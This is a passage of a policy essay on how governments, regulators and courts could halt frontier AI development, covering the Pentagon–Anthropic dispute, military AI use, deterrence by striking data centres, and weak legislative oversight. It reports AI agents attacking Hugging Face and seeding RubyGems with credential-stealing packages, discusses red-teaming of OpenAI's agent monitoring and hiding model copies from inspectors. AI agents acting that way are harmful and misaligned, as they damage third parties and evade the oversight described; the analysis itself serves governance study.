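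Each side could claim to be defending democracy. Hegseth said unelected company executives should not hold a veto over the armed forces, while Anthropic said some uses of AI would undermine democratic values. Both courts accepted that the Pentagon may choose another supplier, but they disagreed about how far it may punish the one it rejects.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not decided whether to grant the request by November 20, when Morse predicted that it probably would (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)). He bases this on only three earlier cases in which the full court reversed rulings for the executive. The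 designation under the 2018 law remains in force while the request is pending.

Hegseth used the Pentagon's buying power to remove limits on AI, but a later secretary could use it to impose them. Under the appeals court's reading, a supplier's behaviour matters regardless of its motives, so the Pentagon might be able to exclude a company whose models deceive their supervisors.

Losing its own contract with the Pentagon would hardly hurt a large laboratory, though. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $25 million a quarter, about 0.25 per cent of what the company spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The boycott was a much bigger threat. Anthropic estimated that the boycott and the other measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. But the company kept developing models, and in April it announced Mythos. Press reports cited by Lin said that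 the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, soon began using it.

### Why the armed forces want the next model

Much of the military's use of Claude went through the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built to analyse intelligence and suggest targets. McNamee's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* cites a Washington Post report that Maven used Claude to identify and rank targets in the war with Iran even after Hegseth blacklisted Anthropic. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

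That speed also has risks. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, and press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

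Replacing Claude was slow. Technicians have to remove it from each system separately, and any replacement must pass strict security reviews before it can handle classified information, according to Scientific American. One expert told the magazine that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes "months and months and months". In September the Pentagon expected to finish moving its classified work to other companies' models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC reported in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (republished in Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026).

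The move took about seven months, a period that included a war. It shows that the armed forces can give up one company's model if they have another to replace it. A halt to development would let them keep the models they already use but deny them better ones. The appeals court said the Pentagon could not rely on AI systems "trapped in amber", but a halt would force it to rely on such systems. Commanders would find that especially hard to accept if they suspected that China was still improving its models.

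The Pentagon is also reorganising around AI. It is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone programmes. The command is meant to start work by October 1, 2027, according to a memo described in DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (December 2026). The command's senior officers will have budgets and careers that depend on better autonomous weapons, and Congress would probably ask their advice on any ban.

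Military officers hold differing views. Retired senior officers and former civilian heads of the armed services filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Military leaders have also accepted limits on weapons. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, supported the nuclear test ban on conditions that included an active programme of underground tests.

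A similar exemption for military laboratories could defeat the purpose of an AI ban, because a superintelligence would be just as dangerous if the military trained it. Barnett warns that even without an exemption, governments may refuse to let foreign inspectors into secret military data centres and research programmes. Their rivals would then be unable to confirm that the military was following the ban there.

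### Force against other countries

If a country defied an international ban, the others would probably try diplomacy and sanctions first. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky argues that they should also say in advance that they will destroy an illegal data centre if everything else fails. He wants the threat stated plainly because some treaties go unenforced and many wars have started when one side misread the other. He cites a historical view that Hitler invaded Poland partly because he mistook polite British warnings for weakness, and he thinks Saddam Hussein made a similar mistake before invading Kuwait in 1990.

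His hardest case is North Korea, which he says may have about 50 nuclear weapons. If North Korea stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he would have the United States and China threaten to destroy the site with a conventional strike unless it was shut down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, since its leaders probably know that doing so would be disastrous for them, but he would accept that risk to keep the ban intact.

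A clear threat may not be enough to deter a country that doubts it will be carried out. Britain publicly promised in March 1939 to defend Poland, and Hitler invaded five months later, in part because he doubted that Britain would keep its promise. To be deterred, North Korea would similarly have to believe that the United States and China would risk a nuclear war over a data centre.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence that does not need a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the AI data company Scale AI at the time. They expect that if one country tried to dominate the others with superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and then, if necessary, with physical attacks on data centres. This threat should deter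 countries from trying. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war, and believe that it already describes relations between the great powers. To make it more stable, they suggest that countries explain how they would respond to particular actions, build large data centres away from cities and let other countries inspect them.

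Their plan would let countries keep building better models as long as none seemed about to gain a decisive advantage, so it would not halt AI development. Yudkowsky wants all countries to stop well before that point. Both plans depend on governments knowing what happens inside foreign data centres.

**Detection.** A government trying to prevent superintelligence would have to act on a forecast, whereas a nuclear attack is obvious once the missiles have been launched. Satellite images would not show what a data centre was training. Even after years of inspections and spying, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that no longer existed. A government that instead underestimated a threat could act too late, and destroying a building does not destroy copies of a model stored elsewhere. Inspectors working under a treaty would reduce both kinds of error in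 the countries that admitted them.

An American strike on a large Chinese data centre, or a Chinese strike on an American one, would be an attack on a nuclear power and could escalate. Even a weak country may respond by hiding its work. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein expanded a secret nuclear weapons programme. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other countries responded with sanctions and talks rather than force, partly because North Korean artillery could devastate Seoul. Yudkowsky could reply that governments thought they could deter a nuclear-armed North Korea, whereas a superintelligence could not be deterred. He may be right, but governments would have to believe this strongly enough to go to war. Barnett thinks the threat of force might help against a few countries that refused to cooperate, but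 that a ban could still fail if those countries had enough untracked chips.

**Legality.** The United Nations Charter forbids countries to attack each other except in self-defence or with the Security Council's permission. Training a model is not an armed attack, so a government that struck first would have to argue that it faced an imminent one, and many countries reject that kind of argument. The Security Council could authorise force against North Korea if its permanent members agreed, but the United States and China could each veto the use of force against themselves. Countries that join a treaty can consent to inspections and penalties for themselves, but not for a country that stays out.

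American law restricts a president less. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents of both parties have ordered limited airstrikes without first asking Congress. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into combat and normally must end the operation within 60 days unless Congress approves it. A president could therefore order the destruction of a foreign data centre before Congress had voted on it.

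## What can regulators, police, prosecutors and courts stop?

A government normally stops a dangerous activity within its borders through a regulator rather than its armed forces. Some regulators can act within days, without a judge and before anyone knows exactly what went wrong.

### Grounding an aircraft and a taxi fleet

On March 10, 2019, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing all 157 people on board. Another had crashed off Indonesia less than five months earlier, killing 189. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, at first insisted that the aircraft was safe. On March 13, after dozens of countries had grounded the plane, it banned every 737 MAX from flying in the United States, according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019).

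A federal law lets the head of the FAA issue orders that take effect immediately in a safety emergency. In 2019, the FAA used such an order to ground two Boeing models after two crashes, before anyone had established the cause of either. *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019) cites similarities between the two flights that investigators had found in wreckage and satellite data, and the possibility of a shared cause. Planes already in the air could land but not take off again. An airline that disobeyed could lose its operating certificate. Airlines had 60 days to ask an appeals court to review the order, but it applied in the meantime.

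The FAA set no date for the planes' return and kept them on the ground for 20 months. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) lists the steps before their return. Boeing changed the flight-control software, the agency audited it, and crews from four airlines tested it. Experts from NASA and the US Air Force who had played no part in the original approval reviewed the changes. The head of the FAA, Steve Dickson, took the new pilot training and flew the plane for two hours. After he lifted the ban in November 2020, airlines still had to modify each aircraft and retrain pilots before using it again, as the FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) explains. Perez finds no comparable process in AI governance.

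The order stopped airlines from flying the 737 MAX, but Boeing kept building it until January 2020 and parked the new planes. Similarly, Anthropic could keep training models while the June 2026 directive kept two of its models offline.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has a comparable power over driverless cars. On October 2, 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi operated by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise. The taxi stopped, then dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The next day Cruise showed DMV officials a video that ended at the first stop, and they learned about the dragging from another agency. On October 24 the California DMV (2023) suspended Cruise's permit for driverless testing. Police could impound any car that violated the order, and requesting a hearing would not pause the suspension. The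 department also suspended Cruise's permit to carry the public but let it keep testing with a human safety driver, according to the *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). Cruise never restarted its driverless service, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024.

On November 11, 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after several had driven into construction zones. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then took its cars off freeways in every city, although the order covered only California. The restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026).

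These regulators could act quickly because airlines and taxi companies already needed their permission to operate. In the United States, an AI developer does not need a permit to start a training run, so there is no permit for officials to suspend. A licensing law would therefore help supporters of a halt even if the regulator began by giving every company a license.

### When a judge blocks a halt

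A regulator with a clear power to stop an activity can still lose in court if it explains its decision badly. On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and started an oil spill. On May 28, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered a six-month moratorium on drilling new deepwater wells, which also halted work on 33 wells already under way. Federal law let his department suspend drilling that threatened serious harm. Companies that served the rigs sued on June 7, and two weeks later a federal judge in New Orleans blocked the moratorium because the department had not adequately justified it.

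In *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar*, Judge Feldman (2010) accepted that the spill was a disaster but found that the department had not explained why its response was so broad. The department's safety report discussed the risks of drilling in more than 1,000 feet of water, yet the moratorium began at 500 feet. The report also implied that seven outside experts had endorsed the moratorium, when five of them had not. Most of the rigs had passed an inspection since the explosion. Feldman thought the department should have considered suspending each rig only until it met the new safety rules.

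David Guest, a lawyer at the environmental group Earthjustice, used the same comparison to defend the moratorium. He argued in *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf* that the government could reasonably ground a fleet of jets after one crashed, until it knew the cause. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Judge’s Injunction Blocking Moratorium on Deepwater Drilling Discounts Statutory Intent* (2010) complained that Feldman had ignored both the emergency and Congress's wish for drilling to stop when necessary. The FAA later had an easier case, since all the planes it grounded had nearly the same design, whereas the oil rigs had different owners, equipment and safety records.

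Salazar announced within hours of the ruling that he would issue a new order. On July 12 he replaced the first moratorium with a second. Appeals court judge Southwick wrote in *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar* (2013) that the second was the same "in scope and substance" but had more evidence and a fuller explanation. The injunction therefore blocked the moratorium for only 20 days. Even during that time, an official warned companies that another was coming, and an oil executive took this as advice not to spend money on restarting.

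Salazar lifted the second moratorium in October. Feldman held Salazar's department in contempt of court and ordered it to pay about $530,000 towards the companies' legal costs. Southwick and his colleagues reversed the contempt ruling because Feldman had forbidden the department only to enforce the May order, not to issue another. The companies also complained that permits remained slow after the moratorium ended, and Feldman granted them another injunction in *Ensco Offshore Co. v. Salazar* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2011).

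If an AI regulator closed every laboratory because one company's agents had escaped, the other companies would cite Feldman's ruling. The regulator would need evidence that their models had the same weakness, or it could suspend each laboratory until that laboratory passed a particular test. If a judge rejected the first order, the regulator could try again with better reasons, as Salazar did. But Salazar already had a law that let him suspend drilling, and an AI regulator would need a similar law to suspend laboratories.

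A temporary halt can also do lasting economic harm. Perez cites research estimating that the drilling moratorium led to the loss of roughly 60,000 jobs on the Gulf Coast. Some rigs left for other parts of the world, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

### Orders to delete a model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices, has made companies destroy AI models. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had used customers' pictures to train face-recognition software without proper consent. Deleting only the pictures would have let the company keep the software, so in 2021 the FTC ordered it to delete any models or algorithms developed even partly from the data, as Perez recounts.

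The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters, and the system wrongly flagged innocent customers. In a settlement with the FTC, the company agreed to a court order that required it to delete the photographs and the models made from them, and banned it from using face recognition in its shops for five years.

The commission could use the same remedy against a frontier developer that had trained a model on unlawfully obtained personal data. It would have much more trouble using it against a model that was trained on lawful data but was dangerous because it was so capable. Both orders also came after the companies had built and used their systems.

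Everalbum and Rite Aid had to confirm the deletions in statements sworn under penalty of perjury, and the commission largely had to trust them. If a company has 40 copies of a model on its training machines, test servers and backups, it can delete 39 in front of an inspector, produce convincing records and keep the last. Searching for identical files would not reliably find that copy, because a little more training changes the numbers in a model and makes it hard to recognise. The company could also have trained a new model on the old one's answers.

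Access logs and employee testimony can make cheating riskier, especially if managers could go to prison for lying. A ban on using a model is easier to check if the use is visible, as when a shop installs cameras, but a developer can run a model in private.

### How often does anyone stop a harmful AI system?

Perez's study of AI incidents began with 1,480 cases from the AI Incident Database, a non-profit's public catalogue of harms and near misses. Perez used 80 of them to develop questions about whether AI was central to the harm, what had stopped the system, and whether anyone could have stopped it. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex separately answered these questions for the other 1,400. Perez resolved their disagreements by fixed rules and personally decided many of the hardest cases. Excluding the 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm left 1,213.

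| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 | 80.1% |
| A decision by its developer or another private organisation | 76 | 6.3% |
| An order from a government agency or the executive | 58 | 4.8% |
| A court order | 41 | 3.4% |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 | 2.8% |
| A built-in technical cut-off | 32 | 2.6% |

Public authorities stopped about 8% of the systems. Nothing stopped 972 of them. In 340 of those cases, someone could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, stopping the system was possible in principle, but nobody had the legal power or the technical means.

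| Kind of harm | Legal or institutional power missing | Technical means missing |
|---|---|---|
| Informational, such as deepfakes | 236 | 50 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |

A new law would have helped most in the first three groups. Preventing physical harm would usually have required inventing a way to detect the danger or stop the system in time. Technical means were also missing in 30 of the 35 cases that involved autonomous systems. Most of these were vehicles and robots, and only six were software agents, so the study contains little evidence about the kind of AI that supporters of a halt worry about.

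The overall figure of 80% depends partly on the definition of a stop. Perez counts Uber's suspension of its driverless tests after a fatal crash, but not a shopping centre's withdrawal of its security robots a few days after one hit a child. The database contains only reported incidents, and people are less likely to report a danger that someone quietly prevented, so stops look rarer than they are.

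The use of language models adds more uncertainty. The models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of cases, but they agreed on whether anyone could have stopped it in only 60%. Perez also rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed five. The large share of missing legal powers depends partly on Perez's decision to classify deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem, although screening for them reliably is not technically possible either. The finding that agencies and courts rarely intervene is firmer, because the share would be only about 16% even if they had stopped twice as many systems.

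Perez surveyed forty legal and policy texts and found seven with binding requirements about stopping AI: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese regulations, two Korean laws and one Vietnamese law. They cover AI that people already use or can buy, so none would stop a training run. California's law requires a provider to revoke a customer's license within 96 hours if the customer modifies an AI system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-made. One of the Korean laws lets the head of any central government agency require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives. Perez doubts this would work in a real emergency, because no particular office has the job of preparing for one.

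### What European regulators can do

The EU's AI Act contains the only binding provision in Perez's survey that lets a public authority act directly against a general-purpose model. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can require a company to restrict access to the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand documents and test the model.

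An amendment to the act that came into force in July 2026 postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff, until December 2027 or August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Those rules require the systems to have a stop button or something similar. The Commission kept its power over general-purpose models, and Perez still listed that power in October.

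That power is much weaker before a model goes on sale. The act applies to models on the EU market, and its reach over models still in development or used only internally is uncertain, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (2026). Some lawyers think a developer that plans to sell a model in Europe must follow the rules from the start of development, but that the Commission cannot enforce them until launch. A company that never sells the model there may avoid the rules altogether.

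In the Hugging Face attack, most of the agents' work came from a model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI reported the attack to the Commission's AI Office, but the attack was easier to bring under the act because a released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also taken part. OpenAI did not report an earlier incident, in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages. Some of the packages tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. The act defines a serious incident mainly by harm to people, infrastructure and property, so a company can argue that many cyberattacks fall outside the definition.

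American regulators may be told even less. Under California's SB 53, developers have to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and the law does not authorize the state's emergency office to demand a technical investigation.

Italy has acted faster than the Commission by using privacy law. On March 30, 2023, its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on April 28, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

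In January 2025 the Garante asked the Chinese companies behind DeepSeek what personal data they collected. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. Two days after announcing its questions, the authority ordered them to stop processing Italians' data. It could do little about the model itself, because DeepSeek had published the weights.

A national regulator can remove a chatbot from a large country almost overnight, at least if the company wants to do business there. But the power of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, depends on the misuse of personal data. OpenAI could keep developing new models in the United States during the four weeks that Italians could not use ChatGPT.

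### Police and prosecutors need a crime

Police officers cannot close a laboratory simply because they think its work is dangerous. In the United States, they normally need a warrant to search it, which a judge can issue only on probable cause that the search will produce evidence of a crime. They may enter without a warrant to save lives in an emergency, such as a fire, but only to deal with that emergency. Training a frontier model is not a crime, although the ban proposed by Sanders and Casar would make it one in some cases.

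Prosecutors can use older laws against some uses of AI. In the June 2026 executive order on frontier AI, Trump told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Perez notes that the order relies on existing laws against hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud. These laws usually require proof of what a person knew or intended. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that anyone at OpenAI meant its agents to attack Hugging Face.

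Lying about an accident is easier to prosecute. In November 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report about the San Francisco crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. French prosecutors searched the Paris offices of the social network X in February 2026, in an investigation that covered sexual deepfakes made with its chatbot, Grok. Such cases can frighten executives into being more careful, but a search for evidence doesn't stop a company from training models elsewhere.

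Law enforcement can sometimes switch software off. In 2011 the US Justice Department went to court to stop Coreflood, a program that criminals had secretly installed on huge numbers of computers to steal banking passwords. A judge let the government replace the criminals' control servers with its own and tell the program to stop running on infected computers in the United States. The government could do this because the people behind Coreflood were breaking laws against fraud and illegal interception. Prosecutors would have no legal basis for asking a judge to stop an AI training run that broke no law.

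### Stopping a training run in court

Suppose Congress passes a law that requires a license for any training run of 10²⁶ operations or more and lets the attorney general ask a court to stop an unlicensed one. An invented company, Calloway, starts such a run in a cloud provider's Ohio data centre. It uses 50,000 chips, each of which performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Together they perform about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations a day, so the run will take about 58 days.

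An engineer at Calloway contacts the government, and on day 40 the attorney general sues. The evidence is the engineer's sworn statement, chip invoices, electricity records and an expert's calculation of the size of the training run. The electricity records alone would not be enough, because Calloway could say it was using the chips to answer customers' questions. The next day the judge issues a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure that normally lasts up to 14 days, and Calloway has to pause with 17 days of training left.

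**The four-factor test.** To keep the run paused until a trial, the government needs a preliminary injunction. Feldman set out the usual test in the drilling case. The side that wants the injunction must show that:

- it will probably win the case;
- it faces irreparable harm without the injunction;
- this harm outweighs the harm that the injunction would do to the other side;
- an injunction would not damage the public interest.

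The government will probably win the case if its calculation is right and Calloway has no license. Irreparable harm is harder to prove. The Supreme Court has held that a mere possibility of it is not enough, and Feldman quoted an earlier ruling that it must be "actual and not theoretical". Suppose the government's experts put the chance that the model would cause a catastrophe at 5%. That is a terrible risk, but a judge could still find that the harm is only possible. Congress could avoid this problem by writing in the law that an unlicensed run is reason enough for an injunction. The law would have to be explicit, because the Supreme Court ruled in a 2024 case involving Starbucks that judges should otherwise apply the usual test.

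Calloway would argue that the pause is ruining the company. If each chip costs $2 an hour, the idle chips cost $2.4 million a day, or about $34 million over two weeks. But developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so Calloway can resume from a saved copy if it wins. The government would reply that money and time are easier to restore than whatever an uncontrolled AI might destroy. When considering the public interest, the judge would probably give a lot of weight to Congress's decision to require a license.

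A private citizen who tried this today would face much greater obstacles. There is no licensing law for Calloway to break, and federal courts hear only cases brought by people who face a concrete injury of their own. A general fear of human extinction probably doesn't qualify. The judge could also require a private plaintiff, unlike the federal government, to put up money to cover Calloway's losses if the injunction turned out to be wrong.

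On day 55 the judge grants the injunction. If the order covered only this run, Calloway could start a nearly identical one under another name, much as Salazar replaced his moratorium. The judge therefore forbids Calloway from conducting any unlicensed run above the limit or continuing this one at another site. Injunctions also bind anyone who knows about them and actively helps the company disobey, so the government sends a copy to the cloud provider. Anyone who breaks a clear order risks being held in contempt, which can mean daily fines or jail.

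In most cases the company's own engineers would stop the run. If they refused, the judge could send federal marshals and a technical expert to the data centre, where they would have the cloud provider's staff save the model and logs, end the job and lock Calloway out of the chips. The site's electricity use should then fall by tens of megawatts, which an inspector could check on the meter.

Pulling the main switch would be a mistake because it could cut off other customers and, as Perez warns, destroy the records the court needs. Perez also describes a 2013 rail disaster in Quebec. Firefighters put out a fire on a parked locomotive and, following railway instructions, left its engine off. The engine had been supplying the air brakes. The train later rolled downhill into Lac-Mégantic, where it derailed and exploded, killing 47 people.

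A training run is easier to stop than an AI agent at work. Perez lists six places where someone could interrupt an agent: the model, the tools it uses, the server that runs its program, the servers that run the model, the chips and the power supply. Messages or payments that the agent sent before the interruption will still go through.

**The appeal.** Calloway can immediately appeal the injunction and ask for a stay, which would suspend the injunction during the appeal. An appeal often takes months, but Calloway needs only 17 days to finish training. If the appeals court granted a stay on day 65, the company could finish on day 82. The government could ask the Supreme Court to step in before then. If the stay remained in place and the government later won the appeal, the model would already exist. A judge could order Calloway to delete it, but would have to rely largely on the company's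 word that it had done so.

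## Why is democratic oversight of technology weak?

Calloway could finish its model before the appeal ended because training takes weeks and appeals take months. Legislatures are slower than courts. Legislators also know less about AI than the companies do and hear more from those companies than from most voters.

### Laws arrive late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, a government could change it cheaply but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people have built businesses and habits around the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British royal commission in the 1900s, which thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

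Amodei describes the same difficulty with AI in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic thought that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or escape human control, but could not tell what form the danger would take. It feared that an early law would impose pointless paperwork and miss the serious risks, so it supported disclosure rules instead. Amodei now wants binding regulation, and worries that governments are at least a year behind.

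METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tracks progress by the length of task that a model can complete in half of its attempts, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this length doubles every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would double about 6.7 times during a 24-month Congress, a roughly 100-fold increase. The table compares this pace with METR's early 2025 estimate of a doubling every seven months.

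| Delay | Growth in task length, doubling every 3.6 months | Growth in task length, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| A six-month appeal | 3 times | 2 times |
| A one-year delay by the House of Lords | 10 times | 3 times |
| One two-year Congress | 100 times | 11 times |

The best public models can already do some tasks that take a person 27 hours. A hundredfold increase would bring that to 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

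The trend may not continue, and the measurements are rough. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, which would still mean growth of between 67 and 170 times over two years. The task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no existing measure gives AI ability a true scale, on which each step means the same improvement. A model that can do tasks a hundred times longer is therefore not a hundred times more capable. Even without an exact scale, though, lawmakers can see that a rule written for the models of January 2027 would soon apply to very different ones.

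Compute thresholds become outdated especially quickly. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The Sanders and Casar bill sets its limit at 10²⁵ operations. If those estimates are right, a model that takes that many operations to train today would take about 10²⁴ in two years at the slow end and about 3 × 10²¹ at the fast end. Congress would have to keep lowering the limit or let an agency do it.

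Legislatures can move quickly when they are frightened. In 2008, within two weeks of the Treasury's request, Congress approved up to $700 billion to rescue the financial system. Banks were already failing, and there was still time to save most of them. But an AI disaster might become visible only when it is too late to act, as Yudkowsky expects.

Collingridge's answer was to prefer choices that are easy to correct. For AI, that would mean keeping track of chips and preparing to stop training runs before deciding whether to stop any. Barnett recommends this because some changes are much harder to undo than others. He thinks a government could probably reverse the political influence of AI companies, but that algorithmic progress or the creation of a dangerous model would be almost impossible to reverse.

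### Companies decide what outsiders see

Acting early requires knowing what the laboratories are building, and most of that knowledge comes from the laboratories themselves. METR got unusually deep access to two of them in 2026, but the companies still controlled much of what it could do under the terms of its work.

In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) describe how an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, both safety organisations, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents. They could read the company's code and interview about a dozen of its staff. They found several weaknesses and wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI, but the public got a much shorter account. Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its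 production safeguards, but METR had not checked.

METR had less access for an October review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its misaligned models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, although the review called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do more harm. After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which a legislator with only the public version could not have known.

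Anthropic used its right to redact in November. METR had been studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of the British House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's redacted report on the company's AI research and development. Pip White, Anthropic's head in Britain, refused on December 4. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, summarised METR's finding that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025, mostly by using AI. White accepted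 that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), in a reply with the same title, asked that day for a confidential copy by December 11.

Anthropic has a good reason for secrecy, since supporters of a halt should not want every laboratory to learn how the leader speeds up its research. But that reason only justifies keeping the evidence from competitors, which Byrne's second request would do. He has little power to enforce the request. In 2019 the House of Commons formally admonished Dominic Cummings, a political strategist, for refusing to appear before a committee, yet less than four months later he was the prime minister's chief adviser.

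Governments also withhold information from legislators. On November 30 a Conservative MP, David Reed, asked whether the British foreign secretary had discussed with American officials any proposal to let their government temporarily halt advanced AI. The answer, in Reed and Elmore (2026), in *USA*, mentions regular engagement and a recent meeting of foreign ministers, but not whether the subject came up. The Trump administration was refusing to release information about its framework for testing new models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026), so neither Congress nor the public can read the standards that companies must meet.

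Employees could fill some of these gaps, but they risk their jobs. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI called it a "breach of trust", said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and denied firing them over safety concerns or for speaking out. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above the company's short-term interests.

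OpenAI has not said what information it accuses the researchers of mishandling, so outsiders cannot judge who is right. Even if OpenAI enforced an ordinary rule, its remaining staff have a new reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator.

### Small groups organise better than large ones

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a few companies can defeat a much larger public. Suppose a safety rule would cost each of five companies $1 billion and be worth $100 to each of 100 million citizens. The citizens would gain $10 billion, twice what the companies would lose. But a company would still have reason to spend $50 million fighting the rule if that bought a 10% chance of defeating it, because the expected saving would be $100 million. A citizen who spends an afternoon writing to Congress barely changes the odds, and if the rule passes she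 gets the $100 whether or not she wrote. Most people therefore sensibly leave the work to others. The five companies can also see which of them has failed to contribute, which is impractical among 100 million citizens.

Even if the rule would save the citizen's life, one more letter still makes almost no difference to whether it passes.

Federal lobbying disclosures fit Olson's account. OpenAI's spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic also spent about $3 million in 2025, and Meta spent about $26 million, though it lobbies on much besides AI. These are small sums for such companies. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about as much on computing every 40 minutes as it had spent on lobbying in all of 2025. If a halt came close to passing, the companies could spend many times more on lobbying, on top of what their super PACs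 already spend on elections.

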